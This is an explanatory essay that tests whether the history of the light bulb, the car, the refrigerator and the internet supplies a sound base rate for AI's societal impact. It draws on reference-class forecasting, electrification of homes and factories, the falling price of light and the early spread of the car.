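# Whether the spread of light bulbs, cars, refrigerators and the internet is a valid base rate for AI's effect on society

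## What the comparison claims and what a base rate requires

People often predict the effect of artificial intelligence (AI) on society by looking at earlier inventions. They argue that the light bulb, the car, the refrigerator and the internet all changed daily life, but that these inventions took decades to spread, people got used to them, and life stayed recognisable. They see AI as one more invention and expect it to follow the same pattern. In this argument, "AI" mostly means generative AI, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which produces text, images or computer code on request.

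That list of four has no single source, but similar lists are common in the public debate. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *The next bubble to pop* (2026), concedes that AI may prove as important as "electricity, the automobile, or the internet". Jamie Dimon, who runs the bank JPMorgan Chase, compared AI to agriculture, electricity and the internet at an event described by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, traces the most careful form of the idea to two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who place AI in the same line of technologies as electricity, the car and the internet.

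A common objection is that, unlike AI, each of the earlier inventions did one definite job from the start. The comparison makes at least three separate predictions, and whether the objection matters depends on which one is being considered.

### Timing, size and adjustment

The timing version of the comparison is that large effects take decades. A commentary in Fortune (2025) illustrates this with the light bulb, which dazzled workers in the 1890s, while the real gains went to companies that used electricity to rethink how they operated. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI's effects to take decades, because its methods, applications and adoption each move at their own pace. Electrification is the favourite precedent for this view. In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, Krugman (2026) thinks it is a good one,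 because studying it helped economists understand the delayed payoff from computers. But he thinks two other episodes deserve equal weight, and neither fits the pattern of a long wait followed by a large reward. No radical new technology drove the productivity boom after the Second World War, and the computer-driven boom of the 1990s and 2000s faded early.

The size version holds that AI will matter no more than electricity did, or no more than indoor plumbing, which the writer Freddie deBoer uses as his test. *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary*, an essay from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, strongly doubts that AI will match electricity, which brought lighting, refrigerators, air conditioning, television and computers. The essay calls even equalling the internet's effect between 1995 and 2020 a very high bar.

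In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records) to place AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards sit at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 24% and level 10 11%, which makes the odds about two to one that AI will have mattered no more than electricity by 2040. The superforecasters' estimates were almost the same. This is decent support for the size version, but a one-in-three chance of something bigger than electricity within fourteen years is far from "more of the same", and both groups had raised their estimates since the previous summer. In an American poll that BetaNews reported in *Half of Americans think AI is a threat,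 the other half don't* (2025), 56% of adults expected AI to surpass the internet's impact. All these figures are opinions, formed partly by the very comparisons at issue.

The adjustment version claims that society will cope with AI as it coped with earlier machines that people feared, by writing rules and finding new jobs. Dimon said that capitalist society is "very good at recreating jobs", and that life gets better in general even when a particular town loses its factory. ITIF expects AI's risks, including deepfakes and rogue users, to prove manageable in the same way. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, shared the stage with Dimon and partly agreed, but said that AI is moving faster than all the earlier technologies and that an economy under unusual strain may behave strangely. As Lichtenberg points out, new demand takes time to appear and workers take time to retrain. The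 adjustment version therefore depends on the timing version. If AI spreads in a few years, society's record of coping with changes that took forty years is weaker evidence that it will cope with AI.

Even when a society adapts to a technology, the people who live through the change may suffer. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the largest transitions hurt most of the people who lived through them. Farming brought more food but then some ten thousand years of worse health, and mortality in industrial Britain rose sharply in the mid-1800s. The essay's longer list of harmful transitions deserves less weight, because its author got the list from ChatGPT and then asked about the harms with a question the author admits was leading. The essay treats refrigeration as an exception that was arguably beneficial from the start and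 remained so. Defenders of the comparison can accept all of this, and even someone who fully accepts the adjustment version can expect a rough couple of decades. In Thompson's summary, "normal" for a new technology includes bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs and a dangerous period before regulation catches up.

### How a forecast starts from a base rate

A base rate is a forecaster's starting point, a figure for how often, how fast or how strongly something happened across a set of past cases. The set of cases is called the reference class. *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, published by the forecasting site Metaculus, notes that people use the two terms interchangeably, along with "outside view" and "prior probability". The distinction matters for AI because two people can agree on how fast the refrigerator spread but disagree about whether it belongs in the reference class.

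The formal method goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, sets it out in three steps. The forecaster picks a class of similar past cases, works out how their outcomes were distributed, and places the new case in that distribution. Flyvbjerg retells a story of Kahneman's to show why the method is useful. Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members guessed they would need 18 to 30 months to finish. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the rest had finished in under seven years. The team carried on and took eight more years.

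A forecast that starts from a reference class can then be adjusted for the details of the case. The forecasting notes *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021) estimate the chance, as of November 2021, that Joe Biden would still be president on 1 November 2024. Of 58 presidential terms, 49 had run their full length, which gives 84%. Biden had already served 288 days, and five of the nine early departures had come sooner than that, so the fair comparison was 49 out of 53, or 92%. The notes then considered his age, 78, and put his risk of natural death at 10.5%. Actuarial tables gave about 15%, which the notes lowered because richer people live longer. Adding 3.5% for assassination and 2% for everything else gave a 16% chance of an early exit, which brought the forecast back to 84%.

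Each adjustment in that example has a stated reason and a number. "AI is different" is also an adjustment, and a fair one to propose, but it needs to specify how AI differs and how much that difference changes the forecast. Even in the presidential example, according to the notes, the last step involved many arbitrary choices, any of which could introduce personal bias.

### Adoption, diffusion and the S-curve

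For inventions, the number people usually want is a speed, which could be the speed of adoption or of diffusion. Adoption is the decision of a person, household or firm to use a technology. Diffusion is the technology's spread through a population, including the changes in work, law and habit that come with it. A family can adopt a car in an afternoon, but the car's diffusion includes filling stations, driving tests and suburbs, and continues long after most families own one.

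Plotted against time, the share of adopters tends to trace a stretched letter S. It creeps along at first, climbs steeply, then flattens as the supply of people who haven't yet adopted runs out. The simplest formula for such a curve is the logistic:

share of adopters = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here t is the year, m is the year in which half the population has adopted, and r sets the pace of adoption. If r = 0.3, adoption grows by about 35% a year at the start, and the share goes from 10% to 90% in a little under 15 years. But the earlier climb from 0.1% to 10% takes nearly 16 years, when few people are paying attention. The same invention can therefore be said to take about 15 years to spread or about 30, depending on when the count starts. If a comparison counts from the invention of electric light but from the launch of ChatGPT for AI, AI will seem to spread very fast, and part of that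 apparent speed will come from the different starting points.

The early part of the curve is almost indistinguishable from exponential growth, so early figures for a technology such as AI can show how fast it is spreading but are almost no help in predicting where the spread will stop. The curve also counts only adopters, not how much they use the technology, so a household with one light bulb counts the same as a household with thirty.

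### What makes a reference class valid

Flyvbjerg's own field, transport projects, offers an example of a sound reference class. In data covering seventy years, forecasts of construction cost were off by an average of 44.7% for rail, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads. A planner can use the rail figure when costing a new railway because the cases are numerous, similar bodies built them under similar pressures, and the outcome (actual cost against forecast cost) means the same thing in every case. But the figure for rail is more than twice the figure for roads, so a planner who combined them would get a misleading estimate.

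The members of a reference class must share whatever drives the outcome. Other differences don't matter, such as a bulb being made of glass and a chatbot of software. If wiring held back electric light, we should ask whether anything comparable holds back AI. According to Flyvbjerg, the class must be broad enough for the statistics to be meaningful but narrow enough for its members to be truly comparable. He also gives two warnings that apply fairly strongly to AI: choosing a class is harder for "new and unfamiliar technologies", and a method built on precedent may miss outcomes that lie outside all precedent.

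The forecaster also has to choose the cases without looking at how they turned out. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* describes a 2016 article that failed to do this and put Donald Trump's chance of winning the presidency at 3%. Its author assumed the conclusion by placing him in a class of candidates who were good with the media but "could never be president", then noted that no member of the class had ever won and raised the resulting zero slightly because of his polling. The four inventions have a milder version of this problem, since all of them succeeded and people remember them because they ended up nearly everywhere. A class containing only successes can't show how often a promising invention becomes universal, and it probably makes inventions in general look more useful and easier to live with than they were.

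The comparison also rests on only four cases. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events with a short record, estimates the chance of something that has never happened in n tries as 1/(n + 2). If none of the four inventions did society lasting and serious damage, which critics of the car would dispute, the formula puts the chance that the next invention will do so at one in six. That is much less reassuring than the comparison sounds. The rule is crude and, according to the notes, gives silly answers when the record is very short. Someone with independent grounds for thinking disasters rare would estimate a chance well below one in six, but that estimate would rest mainly on those grounds and very little on the four inventions.

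Finally, the outcome needs the same definition for every technology. Saying that refrigerators, the internet and cars all "spread over decades" can easily mix three different measures: the share of homes that own a refrigerator, the share of people who go online, and the car's effect on the shape of cities.

By these standards, the popular list is an odd mix of two household appliances, a vehicle and a network. A bulb or a refrigerator is a finished product that needs only electricity to work, while a car needs roads and fuel, and a network is worth little until other people join it. The cases also aren't independent. The bulb and the electric refrigerator both required wired houses, so a delay in wiring would show up twice in the average. General-purpose technologies are used across most of the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. If they are the intended class, electricity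 belongs on the list, and the refrigerator is one of its products.

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, offers a useful term for comparisons of this sort, "analogy". He describes an analogy as like a reference class with lower standards, because there can be fewer cases and the likeness can be weaker. He accepts analogies but objects to people giving them the credibility that reference classes earned elsewhere. The usual remedy is to consult several classes and see how far the answers differ. *Multitudinous outside views*, written by a superforecaster, recommends this for AI in particular and predicts that a dozen AI researchers would propose at least another dozen classes.

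### The day-one argument and its two uses

The objection from first uses, hereafter the day-one argument, is that each earlier invention solved a specific problem as soon as it appeared. The bulb lit rooms, the car carried people, and the refrigerator kept milk from spoiling. According to this argument, AI had no such use when it arrived, so it belongs in a different class. People who accept this draw opposite conclusions from it.

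Sceptics conclude that the comparison is too favourable to AI. Axios's *Generative AI is still a solution in search of a problem* (2024) reported that several thoughtful users had tried the tools and found no lasting place for them, though it granted that the tools were already good coding assistants. By spring 2026, the complaint had shifted from usefulness to motive. Newport's *Who Asked For This?* quoted the journalist Elizabeth Lopatto's charge that language models, like NFTs and the metaverse, "are not built to really solve a market problem". Lopatto in effect proposes a rival reference class of recent products that investors wanted more than customers did. Her class is open to the same criticism as the list of four, but with the opposite bias, because she chose failed products and the list consists of successful ones. Newport thinks language models clearly have the most potential of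 her three examples.

The opposite camp concludes that the comparison understates AI's effect on society. Ojha writes in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* that most past technologies automated particular domains, as tractors did for farming, whereas AI is aimed at thinking in general. On this view, AI's lack of a specific first job is a sign of breadth. A general intelligence, meaning a system able to learn and carry out most of the mental work people do, has no single problem to solve because it could take on nearly all of them, including building its successor. Thompson remarks that although cars changed the world, they did not turn themselves into fighter jets. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project bases its main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor on the possibility that AI could build its successor.

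So the day-one argument can't settle by itself which way to adjust the forecast. AI could have had no specific job on its first day because it had too few uses or because it had too many, and telling which takes evidence about what people do with it. Both conclusions could also be right, since the lack of a first use mostly affects how soon people adopt a technology, while the number of uses mostly affects how large its effect becomes. A technology could start slowly because people can't see what it is for, as the sceptics argue, and still end up having an enormous effect because it has so many uses, as the other camp argues.

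Both camps also assume that the historical half of the argument is true, which is doubtful. Axios itself noted that the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone each went through a period when people asked what they were supposed to do with it.

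## Electric light and electric power

Of the four inventions in the comparison, the light bulb fits the day-one argument best. People already paid for artificial light, which had many drawbacks. In May 1743 the president of Harvard noted that his household had spent two days making 78 pounds of candles, and six months later he noted that they were all gone, according to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*. The candles were made of tallow, an animal fat that smoked and stank. Nineteenth-century gas and kerosene lamps gave cheaper light, but they dripped, smelled, started fires, and left soot on the ceiling and fumes in the room. An electric bulb had no open flame, so its owner was rid of the soot and fumes from the first evening.

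It is hard to give the light bulb a starting date. Inventors were working on incandescent lighting as early as 1802, according to the EPRI Journal (1979), the magazine of an American electricity research institute, so it was experimental for more than seventy years before Thomas Edison's carbon-filament lamp of 1879. Edison began by studying the gas industry's distribution, customers and economics. He knew people wanted light because gas companies were already selling it to them. His bulbs also needed a supply of current, so in September 1882 he opened a generating station on Pearl Street in lower Manhattan. Its first customers were nearby businesses, including J. P. Morgan's bank and The New York Times.

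### Forty years of competition with gas

Electric light was cleaner than gas from the start, but not cheaper. In Britain it became cheaper than gas only in the 1920s, according to Our World in Data. One reason is that gas lighting kept improving. A candle gives about 13 lumens of light, and a lumen-hour is one lumen shining for an hour. A kilowatt-hour of gas produced 68 lumen-hours in 1800 and 880 by 1950, according to Our World in Data's *Light at Night*. Electric lamps eventually produced thousands, but electricity was expensive for decades. In the United States, household electricity prices fell by about two thirds between 1900 and 1932.

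In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David put the share of American homes with electric light at 3% in 1899, twenty years after Edison's lamp. According to Shmoop's study guide *The 1920s Statistics*, the share of homes with electricity rose from about 8% in 1907 to 35% in 1920 and 68% in 1929. The share stalled in the Depression, then reached roughly 80% by 1940 and passed 90% by 1950.

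The figures from 1907 to 1929 closely follow a logistic curve with r at about 0.15. At that rate, the rise from 10% to 90% would have taken 29 years and ended around 1939, but it took most of another decade. Wiring the country was slow and required a new trade. The 1900 census was the first to count electricians as a separate occupation. It ​counted 50,717, and by 1920 there were 212,964, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*.

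Farms account for most of the extra delay. In 1930 only about one in ten farms had access to electricity, compared with nearly nine in ten other homes, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Farmers had plenty of uses for it. In 1923 a trade association of electric companies arranged free power and appliances for a handful of farms in Red Wing, Minnesota, and the families reported being much more productive and happier. This suggests that farms didn't lag because electricity was of little use to them, although a few farms with free power can't show what farmers would have paid for it.

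The obstacle to electrifying American farms was the cost of the line and who would pay for it. According to the NRECA, the association of America's rural electric cooperatives, utilities rarely ran wires more than a mile or two beyond a town, and only after calculating the revenue from each farm along the way. Cooke (1935), in *Electrifying the Countryside*, complained that power companies treated farmers as small customers and charged them notoriously high household rates, when they could have bought large amounts of power for machinery. About 90% of farms in Germany and Japan had electricity by 1935, compared with 10.9% in the United States. After President Roosevelt created a federal agency for rural electrification that year, the US share rose to 25% by 1940.

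The base rate for the spread of electric light differs greatly between countries, and between towns and rural areas within a country. The bulb was equally useful in all these places, but how fast it spread depended on wires, prices and public policy. A technology with an obvious first use can therefore still spread slowly.

### The price of light

The share of homes with electricity also doesn't show how much light people used or what it cost them. In the mid-1990s the Yale economist William Nordhaus tried to measure this cost. As the BBC tells it, he burned 20 pounds of wood and recorded the firelight with a light meter until the fire died three hours later. He then filled a Roman lamp with sesame oil, and an eggcupful burned all day with a brighter, steadier flame. Knowing how much light each source gave, he could calculate the price of a fixed quantity of light in any period, whatever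 device produced it. He also expressed the price in hours of work, so that light from gathered firewood could be compared with light bought with wages.

Sixty hours of gathering and chopping wood yields about 1,000 lumen-hours, as much light as a modern bulb gives in 54 minutes. By 1900, sixty hours of work bought ten days of continuous light from Edison's bulbs. The same amount of work bought more than five months of light in 1920, ten years in 1990, and 52 years soon afterwards, when compact fluorescent bulbs arrived. An hour of work then provided about 500,000 times as much light as it had with a wood fire. Most of that increase came after the bulb was already on sale. Light per hour of work rose about 270-fold between the wood fire and 1900, and about 1,900-fold in the nine decades that followed.

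Better lamps explain only part of the later fall in the cost of light. HumanProgress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now* cites Nordhaus's figures of about 0.25 lumens per watt for an early gas lamp, 2.6 for an electric bulb of 1883, and 68 for a compact fluorescent bulb of 1992. Bulbs therefore improved about 26-fold after 1883. Cheaper electricity and higher wages must account for the remaining factor of 70 or so, a larger share than the improvement in bulbs.

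Ordinary price indexes missed nearly all of the fall in the price of light. Statisticians track the prices of the things people buy, such as candles, then kerosene, then electricity, and they struggle when a new product replaces an old one. If an hour of candlelight costs one cent and an hour of bulb light costs two, the price of an hour of lighting appears to double. But if the bulb gives a hundred times as much light, the price per lumen-hour has fallen fiftyfold. *The Trouble with GDP* (2017) reports Nordhaus's finding that, from 1800 to 1992, the price of light rose three- to fivefold by the conventional method but fell more than a hundredfold per lumen-hour. The two methods differ by a factor of at least 300.

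Independent work on British prices also shows that light became much cheaper. According to Our World in Data, which uses a series by the economic historians Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson, a million lumen-hours cost about £34,000 in the 1300s and £2.15 in 2023, in 2000 prices. This 16,000-fold fall is smaller than Nordhaus's, partly because the series starts with medieval lighting instead of a prehistoric fire, and partly because it adjusts for inflation instead of counting hours of work. People responded by using far more light. Consumption per person in Britain grew 11,800-fold between 1800 and 2000, from 1,100 lumen-hours, less than an hour of light from a modern bulb.

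If official statistics understate what earlier inventions did for people, as these results suggest they do for light, a base rate for the size of AI's effect taken from those statistics will be too low. The same statistics may also undercount AI's effect. Light is probably an extreme case, though. A single physical unit measures most of what people want from a lamp, and nobody has a comparable unit for what they want from a car or a conversation.

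### One motor in place of one engine

Edison's power stations sold electricity for lighting at night and had spare capacity during the day. Supplying daytime power cost his company little extra, so it encouraged factories to use electric motors. Unlike households with smoky lamps, factory owners had no pressing need for electricity, because steam engines and water wheels already drove their machines.

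Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, reconstructs what happened next, largely from engineers' accounts to their professional societies and trade journals at the time. In a typical factory, one steam engine turned iron or steel line shafts, about three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected these to shorter shafts, and those to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafting. The shafts and belts ran from morning to night, however few machines were in use. Between a third and three quarters of the engine's power went into turning the shafts. When a shaft broke, a whole room or even the whole factory could stop.

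Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. For larger plants, the obvious way to use a motor was to replace the steam engine with it and change nothing else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the new motors sat in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and one of them drove 1,200 looms through the old system of shafts and belts. The change let the mill take its power from a dam upriver. Small workshops often found a motor cheaper to run than a small steam engine, and printers and textile makers liked the cleanliness and steady speed.

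But the savings could never be large, because power was a minor expense. Fuel or purchased electricity made up between 0.5% and 3% of the cost of a finished product. Even a later, improved arrangement typically cut coal use by only 20 to 25%, or less than 1% of total cost. Steam often remained cheaper in big plants. Factories that kept the shafts also still had the friction, dirt, breakdowns and rows of machines.

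An improved arrangement called group drive spread in the 1890s. Manufacturers split the shafting into short sections, each with its own motor and cluster of machines. General Electric's plant in Schenectady had 43 motors turning 5,260 feet of shafting, and its managers could shut down any section they weren't using. A cotton mill in Columbia, South Carolina, chose a General Electric design with 17 motors on the ceiling, even though it was the most expensive bid, partly because those motors gave off no sparks in the lint-filled air. Architects could design factories with separate wings and specialised workshops, because no single shaft had to reach every room.

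### A motor on every machine

The last step was unit drive, which removed the shafts and gave each machine its own motor. Most engineers in the 1890s advised against it for all but the largest machines, with good reason. Machines in a group rarely need full power at the same moment, so they can share a fairly small motor, but a machine with its own motor needs one big enough for its own peak. Unit drive therefore often required five to seven times as much motor capacity.

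Owners recovered the expense in ways that had little to do with power. They could arrange machines in the order the work required, so materials moved forward through the building instead of back and forth between departments. With the belts gone, overhead cranes could travel anywhere, and workers could carry portable tools to a large workpiece instead of hauling it to a machine. Rooms became cleaner and brighter. A breakdown stopped only one machine. Owners could add a department without rehanging shafts, and roofs could be lighter because they no longer had to support the shafts. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area.

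In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that output had often risen by 20 or 30%, or more, with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Enthusiasts probably supplied many of those reports, so the average factory may have gained less. Still, engineers had found the main use of electric power within about twenty years of the first factory motor, and much of the famous forty-year delay came after that.

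Devine gives several reasons for the delay. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts and pulleys, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their range to individual motors. Factories also had to wait for utilities to supply cheap electricity. In 1909 they still generated the current for 64% of their motor capacity, but by 1919 purchased electricity drove 57% of it. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, put more weight on the fact that the old factories still worked, so owners had no financial reason to scrap them. They say electrification gained real momentum between 1914 and 1917, when regional utilities' rates fell substantially, helped by political changes that freed the companies from regulation by individual towns. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* adds that owners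 may have struggled to work out what the new technology made possible.

If the delay came mostly from buildings and machinery that were too good to throw away, it should recur only with technologies that require owners to replace expensive equipment. But a similar delay could occur with almost any technology, including software, if the main cause was the difficulty of imagining a different way to work.

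The best evidence on this point comes from *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron 2025), which followed 714 North Carolina cotton mills from 1905 to 1926, as the share using electricity rose from 5% to 83%. Steam-powered mills were more likely to switch than water-powered ones, which suggests that existing investments held owners back. Corporations were more likely to switch than partnerships or individual owners, probably because they could raise money more easily. Being near a hydroelectric plant also made switching more likely, but only within 30 kilometres. These findings point to money and infrastructure, but they don't rule out a failure of imagination, which is much harder to find in factory records.

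Electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving American factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. The resulting gains in productivity appeared in the last of those decades. According to David and Wright, total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling since at least 1879, rose by about half over the same decade.

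Electric light and factory power can be compared because they drew on the same supply of electricity. Household light had an obvious use from the first evening, while the most valuable use of factory power emerged slowly and took about forty years to show up in the productivity figures. Light still did not spread faster. Factories got half their driving power from electric motors by about 1918, while half of American homes had electricity only around 1924. The comparison is imperfect because one measure counts horsepower and the other counts homes, and a large factory had more money for wiring than a household did. But it suggests that an obvious first use determines how soon each buyer benefits and has much less influence on how quickly the number of buyers grows.

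### General-purpose technologies

Economists use the factory motor as their standard example of a general-purpose technology. A 1995 paper by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the concept its usual form. They stressed that such a technology, besides being widely used and steadily improving, makes innovation more productive in the sectors that use it, which they called "innovational complementarities". In a passage that David and Wright quote, they write that most such technologies open up opportunities "rather than offering complete, final solutions". Their example is the electric motor, whose benefits went well beyond cheaper energy to include more efficient factory design.

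Innovational complementarities also help explain why the benefits can come late. A toolmaker has little reason to redesign a lathe around an electric motor until factories have cheap current, and a utility has less reason to build a large power station until factories have machines that will use it. Each side's investment raises the return on the other's, but each is tempted to wait for the other to invest first. Some utilities tried to solve this problem themselves. In 1905, Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation for free.

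In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask whether AI will turn out to be a light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope, and explain how the economic effects of the first two differ. (A dynamo is an electric generator, and economists often use the word for electric power as a whole.) Good lighting makes workers more productive, so productivity grows faster while workplaces are installing bulbs. Once they all have them, output per hour stays higher, but lighting no longer adds to its growth. If better lighting raised output per hour by 2% in total and took twenty years to spread, it would add about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth over those years and nothing afterwards. Electric power added to growth for longer because it led to new factory layouts, products and processes, each with its own period of adoption.

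Electric light and electric power aren't entirely separate cases. Baily and colleagues note that demand for light led to central power stations, which factories later used as well. Lighting, a narrow product with an obvious use, therefore paid for some of the infrastructure of electric power, a much broader one.

The definition is also loose enough to fit many technologies. Baily and colleagues reproduce a list of sixteen, from the domestication of plants to the internet. It includes electricity, the motor vehicle and the internet, but not the light bulb or the refrigerator. David and Wright worry that the concept is "getting out of hand". They doubt that history has contained so many separate revolutions, and suggest that some items on such lists are offshoots of more fundamental breakthroughs. Anyone who wants a base rate for general-purpose technologies must first decide which entries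 count as separate, because merging or splitting a few changes both the number of cases and the average.

### How far the factory story generalises

Electrification was only one cause of the surge in American factory productivity in the 1920s, though the usual account of a long wait followed by a sudden reward leaves out some of the others. Damron reports that studies attribute between a quarter and a half of the growth in manufacturing productivity between 1919 and 1929 to electrification. Among the other causes, David and Wright stress the end of mass immigration from Europe. Immigration had averaged more than a million people a year in the decade before 1914, until war and then legislation cut it off. Industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher, relative to general prices, than they had been ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and tried harder to keep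 them, just as the new factories needed reliable workers. Without that coincidence, the surge might well have been smaller or slower. In a longer version of his paper on the dynamo, David also treats the transition as dependent on circumstances and on earlier events.

The timing is also open to question. Ristuccia and Solomou (2002), in *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, separated the long-run trend in output per worker from the business cycle. They found that the US trend began to speed up around 1906 and levelled off at a higher rate after 1924, so part of the 1920s boom was cyclical. If they are right, the delay between the first factory motor and the first clear effect on productivity was closer to 25 years than to the popular figure of 40, which depends on treating the 1920s as the start of the effect. They use a different measure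 of productivity from David and Wright, so the two accounts don't flatly contradict each other.

The evidence from other countries is mixed. Britain and Japan electrified their factories and saw productivity growth accelerate, mostly in the late 1920s and the 1930s. Germany also electrified, but Ristuccia and Solomou found no comparable acceleration. Output per worker in German manufacturing grew by 2.8% a year from 1925 to 1938, about the same as in its good years before the First World War. They attribute this to the aftermath of the war, hyperinflation, the Depression and heavy state control of industry, and conclude that electricity may have been necessary for faster growth but was not sufficient. Their explanation is plausible, but they could hardly test it with only four countries.

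Comparisons between countries also depend on whether one measures adoption, as the share of factory power that is electric, or intensity of use, as electricity per worker. David and Wright report that by 1930 Japan had gone further than the United States in replacing older power sources with electricity, yet the typical American factory worker had far more electric horsepower than the typical Japanese one. British factories had caught up with American ones in adoption by the late 1930s, but they used much less electricity per worker. David and Wright take the speed of the British and Japanese conversions as a sign that later adopters can skip the pioneer's mistakes. If so, a base rate from American factories alone would overstate how long a technology takes to spread once someone else has worked out how to use it.

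Damron's factory records show that electrified factories became more productive than their rivals, and the extra capital and energy they used explain little of the increase in output per worker. Owners did not use electricity to make better products or run night shifts, two benefits often attributed to it. Average wages rose, with the largest gains going to the best-paid workers, while workers' share of the value of output fell. On average, these factories support the adjustment version of the comparison, but they also show that a technology can raise the average wage while widening the gap between workers.

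The earlier change from water power to steam is a useful comparison because it happened in the same kind of factory. Like electricity, steam spread slowly because mill owners had money tied up in older equipment, in this case water wheels. But Devine points out that the switch to steam required nothing like the later redesign of factories for electric power. Owners kept the shafts and belts, and chose steam because it was cheaper or because it let them build away from rivers and run all year. Both changes give reason to expect that people will be slow to replace equipment that still works, but only electrification gives reason to expect a long delay followed by a surge.

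## The car

The car eventually replaced the horse, but for a long time the horse was better for most journeys. Karl Benz patented his motor car in Germany in 1886, when the idea was already more than a century old. In 1769 a French engineer had mounted a steam engine on a giant tricycle to haul artillery, and it could travel at 2.25 miles an hour for fifteen minutes at a time. Benz's car was far more practical, but it cost about $1,000, a lot of money at the time, according to *Henry Ford Does AI* (Loukides, 2024). The United States had four registered cars in 1895 and 8,000 in 1900, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Automobile Registrations, Passenger Cars, Total for United States*.

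These first cars solved no obvious problem, since most of the buyers were rich city people who already had carriages, trains and streetcars. *Users as Agents of Technological Change* (Kline and Pinch, 1996) describes the early car as expensive, unreliable and loud. Farmers earned money by using their horses to tow cars that had broken down or sunk into the mud, and the editor of an influential farm paper recalled in 1908 that country people had called the car "the rich man's plaything". Everyone could see what a car was for, as the day-one argument says, but a household that had to reach town on a wet day in 1900 did better with a horse. The first buyers mainly got speed and an exciting day out.

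Some people still expected the car to become universal. In 1900 the manufacturer Albert Pope predicted that large American cities would have more cars than horses within ten years (Flink, *Car Culture*). Pope was too early. In 1910 the country had about seven non-farm horses for every car, but by 1920 it had nearly five cars for every non-farm horse.

### The Model T and mass ownership

Henry Ford's Model T went on sale in 1908 at about $850, when competing cars cost $2,000 to $3,000. Ford's assembly line, started in 1913, cut the time to build a car from 13 hours to about 90 minutes. By 1925 the price had fallen 69% to $260. Prices in general had risen steeply, so the real fall was larger.

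The Federal Highway Administration's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations* (1997) gives the number of cars each year, and dividing the population by that number shows how common cars were.

| Year | Registered cars | People per car |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 8,000 | 9,500 |
| 1910 | 458,000 | 200 |
| 1920 | 8.1 million | 13 |
| 1930 | 23.0 million | 5.3 |
| 1940 | 27.5 million | 4.8 |
| 1950 | 40.3 million | 3.7 |
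| 1960 | 61.7 million | 2.9 |

The number of cars grew by about 41% a year until 1920, by 11% a year in the 1920s, and by less than 3% a year over the next two decades, which included the Depression and the Second World War. *The Road to Autopia* quotes a working-class mother of nine in the 1920s: "We'd rather do without clothes than give up the car." When a government inspector asked a farm woman why her family had bought a car before installing indoor plumbing, she replied that you can't go to town in a bathtub. Few owners gave up their cars even in the worst of the Depression, when registrations fell by only 11% between 1929 and 1933.

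Even a cheap car needed passable roads, fuel and someone to repair it. A woman in Maine complained in 1909 that country roads were impassable for half the year. Early drivers often bought fuel by the can from shops, and filling stations became common only in the 1910s and 1920s. Ford's Model T reduced some of these difficulties. It sat high enough to clear ruts and had a powerful engine for its weight. Spare parts were easy to buy, and owners could do repairs with tools most of them already had. Many farmers also had experience with steam and gasoline engines, which helped where repair shops were rare.

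By 1920, 30% of farm households owned a car, compared with 24% of other households, but electricity reached farms long after it reached other homes. Kline and Pinch also cite a 1929 survey of 538 prosperous Minnesota farms, of which more than 90% had a car but only a little over a third had electricity. These farmers could afford modern equipment, so the most likely explanation is that a Model T could run on bad roads with a can of fuel, while an electric bulb needed a wire to a generator. On American farms, at least, adoption seems to have depended more on how much infrastructure the first customer needed than on how obvious the use was.

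### A portable engine for farm work

Farmers fought the car for years before adopting it. Early motorists frightened horses and ran over chickens, and in the first decade of the twentieth century farmers stoned drivers, shot at them and booby-trapped roads. In 1909 farmers near Sacramento dug ditches across several roads and trapped thirteen cars. Some counties in Pennsylvania and West Virginia banned cars, and Vermont required a person carrying a red flag to walk in front of each one. Kline and Pinch argue that if this resistance had succeeded, the car might have remained a vehicle for short trips in cities. The resistance faded as manufacturers began to sell cheaper cars that could handle country roads.

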